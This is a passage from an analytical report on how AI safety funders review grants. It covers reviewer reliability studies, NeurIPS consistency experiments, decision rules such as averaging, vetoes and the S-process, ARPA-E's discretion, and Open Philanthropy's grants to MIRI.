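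Erosheva and colleagues objected that all 25 applications had already won funding, on either the first or the second attempt, which put them in roughly the top 18% of applications. When all the proposals are good, τ² is small, and the reliability falls towards zero even if reviewers are just as careful. The sample was also small, with 83 ratings, or about three per application. With so few ratings, the usual statistical methods can give an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is higher. Pier's estimate of 0 had a confidence interval that reached 0.14.

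The same reviewers can look fairly reliable or completely arbitrary, depending on the range of applications a researcher includes. Erosheva and colleagues used scores for 2,076 applications of every quality and estimated the reliability of one reviewer at 0.34. They then ranked the applications by average score and dropped the weakest. Once they had dropped a little under a third, the estimated reliability for the rest was zero.

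This is a good answer to the claim that grant review is a lottery, but it is less reassuring for a funder with many strong applicants. AISI's Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of applications, so its hardest choices were among proposals near the top, where agreement in other fields is weakest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones. Their scores differed more on the poor applications, but this mattered less because both scores were usually on the same side of the funding cutoff.

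Reviewers might distinguish better between strong proposals if funders asked a different question. The National Institutes of Health tells reviewers to score each application against the full range of possible applications. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that comparing strong proposals directly, or using separate reviewers for the final stage, could reveal finer distinctions, but they did not test either idea. A coarser question may also produce more agreement. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* describes a comparison of two review processes on the same 248 proposals. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for the full ranking and 0.44 when the only categories were clearly fundable and everything else.

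Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a somewhat wider range of proposals and far more reviews. Each of 412 scientists scored three of 48 proposals to the National Institutes of Health, so each proposal had about 26 reviews. Half of the proposals had been rejected at first and funded only after revision, and the reviewers saw the rejected versions. Three reviewers together still had a reliability of only 0.2, which corresponds to about 0.08 for a single reviewer, and it would have taken 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Because all of the projects eventually won funding, very weak proposals were probably missing here too.

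Reviewers in that experiment agreed most about the lead researcher and least about the importance of the project. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on importance would have required 17 to 21 reviewers, depending on the measure. Forscher and colleagues suspect that people are easier to score because reviewers can count their publications and earlier grants. A funder could increase agreement by giving more weight to track records, but that would favour established researchers and would not necessarily select better projects.

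### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has run the clearest tests of whether a second committee would make the same decision. Its reviewers judge finished papers, not proposals, but the subject is close to technical AI safety research, and many papers on testing or training language models could have come from an AI safety grant.

In 2014 the conference's organisers randomly chose about 10% of submissions and sent each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

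| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

The 2021 organisers repeated the test on a larger scale because many researchers believed that the conference's growth had made its decisions more arbitrary. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Again, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had grown more than fivefold, but its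 decisions were about as consistent as before.

The committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. If the conference had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or a short spotlight presentation, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. The acceptance rate would have been about 3%, lower than the Alignment Project's. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

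Unanimity within a committee was a poor predictor of what the other committee would decide. For 24 papers, the members of each committee all agreed with one another, but the two committees reached opposite conclusions. Carnes and Pier (2017) similarly found that when reviewers discussed applications to the National Institutes of Health, they came to agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within each panel, but −0.05 between panels.

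Cortes and Lawrence also divided each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it (estimated variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24) and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper (1.27). Harshness was again the smallest part, and once they had removed it, shared quality and individual opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores.

This estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. If shared quality accounted for half of each corrected score, the averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. The committees' averages correlated at 0.55, which corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.3 for one reviewer. In 2021 the correlation was about 0.58. Single reviewers of machine-learning papers therefore seem to agree only slightly more than most grant reviewers do.

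Reviewers can also agree without being accurate. Two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citations. They found no significant correlation for accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising weak papers but not the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, but the conclusion fits the evidence from grant review.

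### How many reviewers would be enough

A reliability of 0.2 for one reviewer is a reasonable working figure from these studies. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, two reviewers together have a reliability of 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33, and a funder would need sixteen to reach 0.8.

The table applies this to a round of 800 applications, about as many as the Alignment Project received, with two hours for each review. The third column assumes the funder picks the 8% with the highest average scores, and that scores and underlying merit both follow a bell curve. The "best" proposals are those that would have the highest average scores if the funder could get an unlimited number of reviews.

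| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability | Share of the best 8% that the funder picks | Hours for 800 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 35% | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 40% | 4,800 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 48% | 8,000 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 66% | 25,600 |

At 1,600 hours a year each, sixteen people would need a year to do 25,600 hours of work. Sixteen people is more than a quarter of the world's AI safety grantmakers, by Hazell's estimate. Even then, the funder would miss about a third of the best proposals.

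Few funders would spend this long on a short expression of interest, and most weak applications don't need sixteen opinions. But using fewer reviewers makes the average score less reliable. When the NSF reduced its minimum from three reviews to two, it cut the reading by a third. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, the reliability of the average fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic for a small field. Reviewers who trained together may overlook the same flaw, so adding a second or third would help less than the formula predicts. For many subjects the funder couldn't find sixteen independent reviewers, however much it paid. Forscher and colleagues suggest that funders unwilling to pay for enough reviews consider a lottery among sound proposals.

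### Disagreement among AI safety funders

No AI safety funder appears to have a published measurement of inter-rater reliability. None seems to have released independent scores from which outsiders could calculate it, or to have had two panels judge the same applications. The nearest thing to a test is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which covered only a few works from one organisation.

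The other evidence comes from people's own accounts of their disagreements. In a public question session in December 2020, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed about funding long-term independent research. One thought that great work was hard to do alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He said some colleagues were more willing to fund independent work because they worried more about bad incentives in universities and other institutions. An independent researcher's chances could therefore depend on which manager picked up the application. Managers also disagreed about whether the fund could learn to evaluate large organisations well enough to support them year after year.

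A 2019 grant shows how this can affect a single proposal. The fund supported a PhD student studying how to limit an AI system's unintended effects on its surroundings. The manager who recommended the grant admired how the student worked, but thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment. Several researchers he had spoken to agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were enthusiastic, and he said that without them he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

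The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks often back different organisations, but the fund set them up to represent different values, so their differences are a poor measure of how much reviewers with the same instructions would disagree.

When one funder backs a project that another has turned down, they may not disagree about its merit. One may have private information that the other lacks, as Muehlhauser suggested about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Funders also differ in their aims and in how much money they have left. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of applications with split results, and using one to measure disagreement about merit would count all of these other differences too.

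We have no direct evidence of reliability in AI safety, but there are reasons to expect it to be lower than 0.2 and reasons to expect it to be higher. Reviewers may hold opposite views about whole research approaches, as Ruth and Daniel did in the previous section. Unusual projects also seem to divide people more. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024), about 600 people scored a summary of a strong proposal, and 55% of them chose the same overall score. When the summary described a risky method and a risky choice of lead researcher, only 29% of its readers chose the most common score. Many AI safety proposals combine an untested method with a junior team.

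However, open calls in AI safety attract applicants ranging from complete beginners to experienced professors. This range makes τ² larger, which should increase reliability. It would help most at the first stage of a call like AISI's, where reviewers reject most applications, and much less with the final choice among those that remain.

A funder could calculate how far its reviewers agree instead of guessing. If it already gets two or more scores for each proposal, it doesn't need extra reviews, but it does need to record the scores reviewers gave before they talked to one another. Scores given after a discussion would make reviewers seem to agree more than they did, as happened in Carnes and Pier's panels. The funder should also include the proposals it rejected, or it will repeat the problem with Pier's sample.

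### When disagreement is useful

After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers showed both committees' reviews to the people who had overseen papers on which the committees reached different decisions, and asked what had happened. They received answers about 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right.

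A funder can do little when reviewers disagree about a borderline proposal, since a third opinion is likely to be just as uncertain. It can do more when one reviewer has found a serious fault that the other missed. This happened with some of the NeurIPS papers, where only one committee noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Suppose one reviewer gives the encoded-reasoning proposal a 3 because a similar detector failed the year before, and another who hasn't heard of that failure gives it an 8. The average of 5.5 leaves out the earlier failure, which is the most important fact in either review. A grantmaker who asks why the scores differ can look up the earlier experiment and check whether the new design avoids its problem.

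Other disagreements, like Ruth and Daniel's, are about what the research is worth, and further checking won't settle them. Whether such a disagreement should count for or against the proposal depends on the funder's decision rule and how much risk it will accept.

Complete agreement can be a bad sign if it means the reviewers are too alike to catch one another's mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that when errors are unavoidable, some inconsistency can keep an unusual kind of work from being rejected every time. This matters more in AI safety than at a conference, because one funder supplies most of the money. If its reviewers all undervalue the same approach, they may agree consistently while researchers who favour it leave the field.

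## How separate opinions are combined into one decision

When reviewers disagree about a proposal, the funder needs a rule for turning their opinions into a yes or a no, and the choice of rule can determine which proposal wins. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from −5 to +5. Proposal X gets 5, 5 and −2, where the negative score means the third reviewer would rather the funder kept its money. Proposal Y gets 3 from everyone, so nobody objects to it, but nobody is excited about it.

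### Averaging

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) averages its fund managers' scores. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, a lead investigator assesses each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The grant passes if the average exceeds a threshold, "likely" between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost every grant passes that stage. The Long-Term Future Fund used the same scale and rule. Its threshold ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 for much of its history and later rose to 2.9.

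Proposal X averages 2.67 and proposal Y averages 3. With a threshold of 2.5, both pass, but if there is money for only one, Y's higher average puts it first. With a threshold of 2.9, only Y passes.

A high threshold gives each scorer something close to a veto. With three scorers and a threshold of 2.9, the scores must add up to more than 8.7. Two perfect scores add up to 10, so a third score of −1.3 or lower blocks the grant regardless of the other two. If the threshold is 2.5, a score of −2.5 or lower is needed to block it. With only two scorers and a threshold of 2.9, even a mildly positive 0.8 blocks a grant that the other scorer gave a perfect score.

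The result also depends on who has time to score. If X's lead investigator gives it 5 and nobody else scores it, X passes easily, but if the sceptic also scores it, the average of the two scores is 1.5 and X fails.

ARM Fund wants to back some projects that will probably fail but would be extremely valuable if they worked, much as a venture capital firm does. Averaging scores on this scale makes that harder. A reviewer who thinks X is a hundred times as valuable as Y can still score X only two points higher, so a low score from one colleague easily outweighs that difference.

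### Vetoes, consensus and champions

Under a veto, one objection is enough to reject a proposal, so X fails and Y passes. This makes sense if a bad grant could do serious harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous AI. But a veto also blocks many good proposals, and larger groups block more of them. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good proposal, a group of three will reject 27% of good proposals, and a group of six will reject 47%.

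A panel that works by consensus talks until its members accept a common recommendation. In its early years, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined this with independent voting. The scores alone don't determine whether such a panel would fund X. The sceptic may know of an earlier experiment that failed, and persuade the two enthusiasts to drop the proposal. Or the sceptic may learn that they misread the method, and withdraw the objection. If nobody changes their mind, a panel that insists on unanimity rejects X, and one that settles for a majority funds it. Consensus therefore makes the best use of reviewers' reasons, but it favours proposals that are easy to defend in a meeting.

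Under a champion rule, the opposite of a veto, one strongly favourable reviewer is enough to fund a proposal. If the rule requires a score of 5, X passes and Y fails. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, mention a Gates Foundation programme and some groups of private investors that choose projects this way. IFP, a US think tank, wants government agencies to try "golden tickets", which let an individual reviewer secure funding for a favourite proposal.

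The champion rule protects unusual ideas, but it can also fund a harmful project that a single reviewer has overrated. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of badly overrating such a project, the chance that at least one will champion it is 27% with three reviewers and 72% with twelve. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. In a small field, the most enthusiastic reviewer is also fairly likely to be the applicant's former colleague or to share their research agenda, so a champion rule needs good safeguards against conflicts of interest.

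Finally, a funder can collect opinions and let one person decide, as ARIA does. That person can ask why a reviewer gave a proposal a low score, and can discount the score if the reviewer doesn't know the method. But the applicant then depends heavily on one person's judgement and tastes.

| Rule | X (5, 5, −2) | Y (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 2.5 | Funded | Funded |
| Average above 2.9 | Rejected | Funded |
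| Any negative score is a veto | Rejected | Funded |
| Panel consensus | Depends on the discussion | Funded if the panel thinks a 3 is good enough |
| One score of 5 is enough | Funded | Rejected |
| One person decides after taking advice | Either | Either |

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". It gives great weight to champions but lets the funder decide how much money each champion directs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the main steps.

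1. Each Recommender estimates how much good every further dollar would do for each applicant. In the 2021 round, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
2. The funder makes similar estimates for the Recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a first dollar, a second, and so on.
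3. Software simulates the grants that would result. The Recommenders take turns giving out small amounts ($1,000 at a time in 2021), each choosing the applicant for whom the next dollar would do most good by their own estimates.
4. The Recommenders meet to discuss their differences and revise their estimates. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. Their estimates become final at the end of the last meeting.
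5. The funder makes final adjustments to the amounts.

Suppose a funder has $500,000 to divide between a team that tests AI models for deception and a team working on mathematical theory. The Recommenders, Elena and Sam, direct $100,000 at a time, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

Elena gives the first $100,000 for the tests a value of 10 and the theory 0. Sam gives the tests 8 and the theory 7. Each positive value falls by 2 for every $100,000 that the team receives, whoever directed it. The funder gives deferring to Elena a value of 6 and deferring to Sam a value of 5, and each of these falls by 2 for every $100,000 that person directs. In this version, each $100,000 goes to the Recommender to whom the funder currently assigns the higher value, and that Recommender passes it to the team to which they currently assign the higher value.

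| Step | Funder's value for Elena / Sam | Who directs the money | Their value for tests / theory | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 5 | Elena | 10 / 0 | Tests |
| 2 | 4 / 5 | Sam | 6 / 7 | Theory |
| 3 | 4 / 3 | Elena | 8 / 0 | Tests |
| 4 | 2 / 3 | Sam | 4 / 5 | Theory |
| 5 | 2 / 1 | Elena | 6 / 0 | Tests |

The tests receive $300,000 and the theory $200,000. Sam initially preferred the tests, but all the money he directs goes to the theory because Elena has already begun funding the tests. If the funder had averaged their estimates instead, the tests would have received $400,000 and the theory $100,000.

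Elena already values the theory at 0, so she can't reduce its grant by rating it lower. She has to persuade Sam or the funder. If she convinces Sam at a meeting that the theory's starting value should be 4 instead of 7, another $100,000 moves to the tests. The funder could also defer less to Sam or change the final amounts.

One advantage over averaging is that harsh and lenient markers have equal influence. If Sam multiplied all his values by ten, he would still rank the teams in the same order at every step, so the grants wouldn't change.

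### What the S-process rewards

In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls seeing few great opportunities when he first served as a Recommender in 2021. Six Recommenders advised on that round, which distributed $9.6 million. In his account of that round, an applicant's grant depended on who most wanted to fund them, and one keen supporter counted for more than a majority.

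He worried that the group could end up funding projects that most of its members thought were harmful, because the formula barely distinguished between members who found a project unimpressive and those who found it terrible. Each Recommender originally had the right to keep a grant off the public list, but not to stop it. The group unanimously gave up this right, because members who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant on the list. Persuasion partly made up for the lack of a veto, and several organisations lost support after other Recommenders called them harmful.

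Recommenders can now publicly disendorse a grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund marks with an asterisk. A disendorsement does not block the grant as a veto would. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks but was still recommended for $119,000, all from the Freedom Track.

In the 2021 round, applicants often needed to convince only one Recommender that a grant was better than nothing, although an enthusiast helped them get more. Any one of the Recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it because they didn't have enough good places to send it. The round therefore only partly supports the criticism that applicants do better by courting one enthusiast than by answering everyone else's doubts. In a round with many strong applicants, one lukewarm supporter might not be enough, because they could run out of money before reaching their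 sixth or seventh choice.

Mowshowitz thought the formula also rewarded applicants for asking for a lot. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to zero at the last useful one. If a round stops funding each applicant when another dollar is worth half as much as the first, an applicant who can use up to $1 million gets $500,000, and an equally good one who can use only $200,000 gets $100,000. Recommenders could reshape the curve to correct for this, but he didn't think they did so fully.

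He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values for harmful projects. He also proposed that, before giving individual Recommenders any money to allocate, the fund should support the organisations that most of them would fund if each alone controlled the whole budget. The fund has since modestly reduced the influence of individual enthusiasm by adding a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated Recommender whose estimates are an equally weighted average of everyone's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the recommended funding in 2024, the year it was introduced, and $3.58 million in 2025, or about 9% and 10% of the totals.

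The simulated Recommender can help applicants with broad but moderate support. In 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. In 2024 it was the only source of money for The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab. It recommended nothing for MIRI in 2025, although the Freedom Track supported MIRI strongly. But its grants are added to those of the tracks, so the Freedom Track may already have provided as much as an average of all the Recommenders would have given MIRI.

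*SFF is very suboptimal*, a Recommender's critique of the 2026 round, argues that the estimates did not always match what people believed. It describes an experienced Recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, and who changed some of them after the critic objected. A reader who thought he might be that Recommender said the limit had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the critique. The critic also suspected that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. In these cases, the software would have calculated precise grants from inputs that did not reflect the Recommenders' views.

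The funder decided how much money each Recommender would direct only at the end. This gave Recommenders a reason to work more than the 30 hours they had agreed to, because those who did more work tended to get larger budgets. It also meant they could hardly predict what any applicant would receive. The head of the company that runs the process replied that Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they had divided up the deeper investigations. The critic still thought the final grants would probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and liked the basic idea of several Recommenders competing to convince the funder.

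### Discretion against scores at ARPA-E

AI safety funders have published no comparison of these rules. The best evidence on letting one person overrule reviewers comes from ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research modelled on DARPA. According to the National Academies, the law gives ARPA-E's programme directors significant discretion in recommending projects and doesn't tie them to reviewers' scores. The directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms, so they have little reason to make cautious choices to protect a long career at the agency.

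Each director designs a programme around a technical target, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and receives outside reviews of every full proposal. Applicants can reply to the reviews before the director makes a recommendation, which the head of the agency nearly always accepts. Goldstein and Kearney used the reviewers' scores to work out which projects a conventional ranking would have funded. They studied 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, which received an average of three reviews each. Directors had selected 31% of them.

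For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney set the score cutoff at which it would have funded as many projects as it actually did. The battery programme funded nine of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. Across the agency, 55% of the 165 completed projects had scored below their programme's cutoff. Directors were still more likely to select higher-scoring proposals, by 19 percentage points for each additional point on the five-point scale.

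Directors seemed to give more weight to a proposal's strongest supporter than to its harshest critic. A higher top score made selection more likely, but once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the top score, the lowest score made no detectable difference. Among proposals with the same average, directors also tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed, although this result was not statistically significant when the analysis left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" did better than expected from their scores. But Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so at least one result this strong would appear by chance about one time in seven.

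Projects with low average scores did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial progress, such as private investment. But projects that had received a low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of only two differences in 15 comparisons, so it may be chance, but it is also consistent with lone critics sometimes noticing real problems.

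This evidence for discretion is encouraging but fairly weak. With only 165 projects, the results can't rule out that low-scoring projects were about 20 percentage points less likely to produce a publication. Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have achieved, and it can take decades to learn whether an energy technology succeeds. The paper also discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E.

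The study also doesn't show that a funder could get the same results from an automatic champion rule. Directors read the reviews and the applicants' replies, gave some reviewers less weight than others, and often tried to cover several technical approaches within a programme. They may have picked out the few low-scoring proposals that deserved funding.

If an AI safety funder copied ARPA-E and let its grantmakers fund projects despite poor reviews, the results would be harder to judge than a battery's cost and energy. The funder could still compare those projects with the ones that reviewers liked.

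## How much one advisor's opinion can carry

A reviewer's formal weight is the share of the decision that the funder's rules give them, such as one vote in three. Their influence is the difference between what the funder decided and what it would have decided without their opinion. Suppose a proposal needs an average score of 2.5, two reviewers give it a 4 and a third gives it a 3. The third reviewer has a third of the vote but no effect on the result. If a technical advisor without a vote then mentions that a similar project failed last year, and the first two reviewers lower their scores to 1 in response, the advisor has changed the decision from approval to rejection.

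Anyone can look up the formal weight of an advisor's opinion in the funder's rules, but its influence is harder to know because that depends on what the funder would have decided without it. Open Philanthropy gave an unusually clear account of one case when it renewed its support for MIRI in 2017.

### The 2017 grant to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after a review that left it unconvinced by MIRI's research. In October 2017 it recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. That was close to the $1.5 million a year it had declined to give in 2016.

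Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the earlier-than-expected increase mainly to a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. No outside reviewer had assessed this result in 2016. The new reviewer was an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was "interested in AI safety" and "generally regarded as outstanding by the ML community". At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors also considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted this description as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

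Its second reason was that it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

The review did not persuade the technical advisors, whose opinions on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. The funder said it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone. The review mattered because it added to what the funder already valued in MIRI, including its long history of work on AI risk and its unusual perspective.

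Without the review, MIRI might still have received some increase, though probably a later or smaller one. Before the renewal, a senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff had put the chance that MIRI's main line of research would help significantly at about 10%, and was ambivalent about paying to expand it. One of this person's reservations was that the research had few strong advocates among AI researchers, and the review supplied one. But opinion inside the funder was already shifting. A discussion of *Bet Payoff 1 OpenPhil MIRI Grant Increase*, a forum post about a wager on MIRI's funding, quotes Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation. He had recommended MIRI to individual donors that year, partly because his views on AI risk had moved towards Eliezer Yudkowsky's and might move further.

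### Whether the update was reasonable

The best argument for the increase is that the funder was betting on a small chance of a very large benefit. The funder said the review had strengthened the case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. If a success would be worth $100 million, raising its probability from 2% to 4% doubles the expected value from $2 million to $4 million, and an advisor could accept the 4% estimate while still expecting the research to fail.

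The reviewer was also better placed to judge the work than most of the professors from 2016, who had no particular reason to know the safety problem and had read papers that MIRI considered less important.

However, a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast will eventually find one. Suppose a qualified reader has a 30% chance of loving work with real merit and a 10% chance of loving work with none. If the funder asks one reader, who loves the work, the odds that it has merit triple. If the funder asks eight readers independently and only one loves it, the odds fall by about half, because the seven lukewarm answers outweigh the enthusiastic one. The 2016 reviewers don't count as lukewarm answers, since they judged other papers. But Open Philanthropy did not say how many qualified people it had asked about logical induction.

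The criteria also gave the funder's existing circle some influence over which reviewer to trust, since a close advisor had to rate the reviewer highly. The third criterion partly checked this influence by relying on the reviewer's reputation in the wider field. The funder published neither the reviewer's name nor the review, so outsiders could not check for ties to MIRI or read the reviewer's reasoning.

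The review also did not fully answer the main objection of 2016, which was that MIRI's programme would do little to reduce the risk from AI even if it went well. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the funder's change of mind as a more favourable view of MIRI's technical output. Good mathematics is some evidence that a group can solve hard problems, but much weaker evidence that it has chosen the right ones. It was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to become more optimistic, but it is harder to judge whether one review justified so much of the increase without knowing what other readers thought.

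### The 2019 grant

Open Philanthropy saw much the same arguments for and against MIRI when it made its next general support grant, but this time a committee's combined judgements set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. Spread evenly, this grant and the 2017 grant together came to about $2.6 million a year.

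Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who read material from several large grantees and met to discuss them. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the allocations. It hoped that involving more people would make its judgements less idiosyncratic and make each grantee accountable to more people.

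Averaging still lets one enthusiastic member raise a grant considerably. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $6 million, the average is $2 million, double what the other four chose. A majority vote would probably have settled on $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to preserve this influence for individual judgement. A persuasive member could have had even more influence, because members discussed grants before voting. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and replaced it with two of its grantmaking teams.

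### How one opinion becomes several

Funders commonly rely on a single investigator's report. At the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager said that the lead investigator's score normally counted double and that only about two people usually voted. With two voters, the lead had two thirds of the formal weight. The fund usually followed the lead's recommendation, perhaps because colleagues agreed, or because they knew little about the proposal beyond what the lead had written. Someone who checked other managers' work at the Long-Term Future Fund said they felt compelled to read the full application when unsure how far to trust a summary, even though this delayed decisions.

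The lead can also influence the other scores, because ARM Fund invites its other fund managers to read the lead's assessment before they score. Suppose a grant needs an average of 2.9, the lead gives it a 4, and a colleague who hadn't read the assessment would give it a 1.5. The average would be 2.75, and the grant would fail. If reading the assessment raises the colleague's score to 2, the average is 3 and the grant passes.

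In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested how much reviewers change their scores after seeing those of others. The study included 369 reviewers and 97 proposals in two grant competitions at a US medical school. Reviewers first scored a proposal alone. Most then saw a range of scores, invented by the researchers but attributed to other reviewers, and could revise their own. On scales of eight and nine points, seeing lower scores reduced a reviewer's score by an average of 0.76 points, and seeing higher ones raised it by 0.45, compared with seeing scores in line with their own. In a small comparison group that saw no other scores, no reviewer changed a score.

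Reviewers who saw lower scores tended to go back and look for weaknesses they had missed. Part of the difference between the effects of criticism and praise may come from the study's design, because reviewers who had given very high or very low scores could usually be pushed in only one direction. Among middling scores, which could move either way, the simplest comparison gives a fall of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. The gap widens again when the analysis compares each reviewer's responses with their own responses to other proposals.

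To see whether this could affect awards, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. Reviewers lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. In this subset, four of the top ten proposals in the first competition and two of the top five in the second would have lost their places. Nobody knows whether the replacements were better, because the researchers did not follow the projects.

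AI safety funders have published no similar experiment. The effect could be larger at ARM Fund, where managers know whose view they are reading and see it before they have a score of their own to defend. But it could also be smaller, because they see one colleague's score, whereas the medical reviewers saw what looked like agreement among several people.

According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 announcement, applications would be mostly public and anyone could comment on them. A reader warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or the best-known names. An organiser replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' private scores from one another but decided against it for that round.

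### Funders who defer to one another

An opinion can also spread from one funder to the next. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes a new organisation that approached at least four funders in the late 2010s. Three deferred to the fourth. It repeatedly postponed its decision and at one point said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly, so the founders had not received a full evaluation from any of the four.

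When another funder knows the subject better, copying its judgement saves time and may lead to a better decision. But a donor who sees that four funders support a project may think four teams have investigated it, when three of them relied on the first. The first investigation may also have been less thorough than donors assume. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated some of its grantees more deeply than it had.

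Funders can also gain by not deferring to others. ARM Fund says its team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of that kind of public communication. It now counts this among its better grants. The team is judging its own choice, but the videos might have started later, or not at all, if it had followed the other funders.

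### How many opinions there really are

A simple formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of extra reviewers. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r. Averaging their opinions is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four opinions count as four if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated (r = 0), and as one if they all make the same mistake (r = 1). At a correlation of 0.8, they count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2.

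| Number of opinions | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, even a very large group gives the funder no more information than 1.25 independent reviewers would. Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots would therefore be more informative than a hundred who had learned the subject from the same teacher.

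The formula concerns errors, so agreement is not a problem in itself, since two reviewers who both like a good proposal may both be right. Nobody seems to have measured r among AI safety reviewers, which would require knowing which of their judgements were mistaken. Copying another funder's decision pushes r towards 1, and shared training or reading the same report probably raises it too.

### When the one opinion is unfavourable

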